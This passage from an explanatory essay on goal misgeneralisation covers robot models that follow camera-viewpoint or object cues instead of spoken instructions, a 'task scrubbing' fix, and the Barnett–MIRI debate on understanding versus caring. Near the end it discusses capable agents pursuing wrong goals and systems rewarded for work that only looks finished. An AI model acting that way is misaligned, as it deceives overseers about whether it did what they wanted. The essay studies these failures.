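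Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) asked in *When Listening Becomes Easier* whether all models are equally prone to this. They trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and tested them with the viewpoints swapped. They counted an episode as a shortcut if the robot went for the object that matched the viewpoint instead of the one in the instruction. The table also shows the results of a remedy they call task scrubbing.

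| Model | Success, usual viewpoints | Success, swapped | Shortcuts, swapped | Success, swapped, with scrubbing | Shortcuts, swapped, with scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 28% | 28% |

SmolVLA usually failed with swapped viewpoints because it lacked skill, but it never took the shortcut. π0, which is much larger, competently went for the wrong object. When the researchers rebuilt SmolVLA around the vision-language model with the best average scores on general tests, the resulting robot did poorly and took many shortcuts. Being better at answering questions about pictures and text did not make a model better at following instructions.

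### Information that does not control the action

Task scrubbing resembles Kim and colleagues' method for removing fur colour, except that it is meant to stop the visual features from revealing the task. After training, a simple new classifier could still identify the task from those features. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the visual features had kept changing during training, which made the instruction a more stable signal to learn from. The visual information remained in the model but no longer controlled what the robot did.

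A similar contest was visible inside the untreated models. In the early layers, the picture pushed the values that lead to an action towards the task that matched the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, the instruction pulled those values back in later layers. In the models prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or went the wrong way.

Forcing a model to give more weight to the words did not reliably make it follow them. When the researchers penalised attention to the picture, their measure of language's influence on the internal values rose above 90% in every model tested, but π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of episodes.

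A physical robot gave similar results. It had to put a cup on the left or right. In the demonstrations, a purple cup always went left with a blue towel in the background, and a green cup always went right with no towel. One model succeeded in every trial with these pairings. When the pairings were broken, it always followed the cup and towel instead of the instruction. After scrubbing, it succeeded every time. The test used one trained model per condition and 20 trials per arrangement.

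Someone watching that robot with the usual cups would have seen it obey every instruction. The demonstrations hadn't required it to use the words, because the cup and towel already showed which task to do. This is stronger evidence than CoinRun that a system can be able to process a request without that ability controlling what it does, since the models had learned language beforehand. It isn't conclusive, because training on movements can damage what a model learned earlier, so the models may have failed partly because they no longer understood the words.

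With π0.5, scrubbing worked in only two of three training runs, and success with the usual viewpoints fell from 66% to 45%. The researchers also had to label the tasks and adjust the scrubbing strength for each model, and they tested only pairs of tasks.

### The dispute over language models

The same distinction is behind a long argument about whether language models have made alignment look easier. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that they have. He was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, and in particular to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger.

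In an early essay, Yudkowsky imagines someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building and who wishes for her to be far from it. A genie grants the wish by throwing her out, because the person didn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse and the magic broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. In both stories, the instruction omits most of what the speaker wants.

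Barnett says MIRI treated two problems as hard: specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and making an AI system care about that function. He thinks GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had gone a long way towards solving the first problem, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what he meant, even when that differed slightly from what he said.

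He argues that people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get a usable answer. This takes more than understanding human values, since a system might understand them and lie about them, or say nothing. In the terms used here, GPT-4 applies the concept when asked. He does not claim that it cares about human values, or that MIRI expected AI systems to be too stupid to understand people.

Researchers at MIRI reply that the difficulty was always getting a system to act on what it understands. Soares wrote that "the hard bit is in making it care". Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, expected superintelligent systems to have trouble modelling reality. On this view, a good answer to an ethical question is further evidence of accurate knowledge, but not of what the system would do with more power.

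A passage that Barnett quotes from MIRI's 2017 research agenda supports both sides. In it, MIRI says that directly programming a rule to identify cats in pictures is implausibly difficult, but that a system can learn to do it from examples. MIRI hoped that machines could learn complex human intentions in a similar way. So MIRI did think specifying those intentions needed work, and Barnett is right that language models have made a good deal of progress on it. People at MIRI have also conceded that they did not expect such language ability so early.

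But the same passage says that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal will pursue it only if it is built to. Its example is that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable don't conclude that contraception is wrong. MIRI therefore drew the distinction between understanding a goal and pursuing it years before GPT-4, and did not invent it to explain GPT-4 away.

Barnett himself says the history matters less than the arguments people make now. One is about how good the specification has to be. Barnett thinks judgement about as good as a person's is enough, and that asking for more would be inconsistent with Yudkowsky's early essays, where the missing information was in the speaker's own head. Others answer that the more powerfully a system optimises, the more exact its objective has to be.

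The fooling pictures favour the second view if the system maximises a score. AlexNet could be right about most photographs of starfish and still give a very high score to a pattern of blue and orange. A language model that rates ordinary situations as well as people do might likewise give a high score to something strange that no one had thought to ask about. However, this is an analogy, and the picture experiments did not test moral judgement. Such mistakes would also matter much less if the system used the ratings to check a few ordinary plans instead of searching for the plan with the highest score.

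The robots' underlying models had learned from text and pictures, yet the camera angle could determine what the robots did. This supports MIRI's point that a system doesn't automatically act on what it knows. It gives less support to the claim that getting a system to do so is nearly all of the difficulty, because a few demonstrations with a third object solved much of the problem for one robot.

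Barnett also predicted that AI systems in the near future would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. That prediction is about what the systems do, so even excellent answers to questions about cauldrons can't confirm it.

### How far image sorting is a guide

The argument from missing examples applies to agents as well as classifiers. If two goals call for the same actions throughout training, training doesn't favour either, however capable the agent is. Earlier training can help, as it did for classifiers first trained on ImageNet. Gerigk and colleagues found that language initially had more influence on a model's actions if the model had already been trained on movements for many different tasks.

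The rates are much less transferable. The robots that took shortcuts in 99% or 100% of episodes had a last round of training that covered only two tasks, with a cue that always revealed the answer. A general-purpose language model trains on a huge variety of requests, so no single cue like a camera angle or a towel could stand in for all of them. But its high success on ordinary requests doesn't rule out a subtler substitute. For example, if people reward work that looks finished, that work will nearly always be finished in the cases they check.

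Mistakes also have different consequences when a system acts, because its actions affect what it encounters next. A classifier that mislabels a dark dog doesn't bring more dark dogs to the shelter. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a capable one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to cause much worse results. Their experiments are too small to test this, since the worst outcome was a missed reward in a game.

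Researchers can find out what an agent pursues the same way they would for a classifier, by looking for a case in which the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behaviour. This was easy in CoinRun, because the researchers could move the coin and see at once whether the agent had reached it. It is harder for tasks such as doing a long piece of research or writing a large program, because people may have trouble telling whether the system did what they wanted or only produced something that looks like it.
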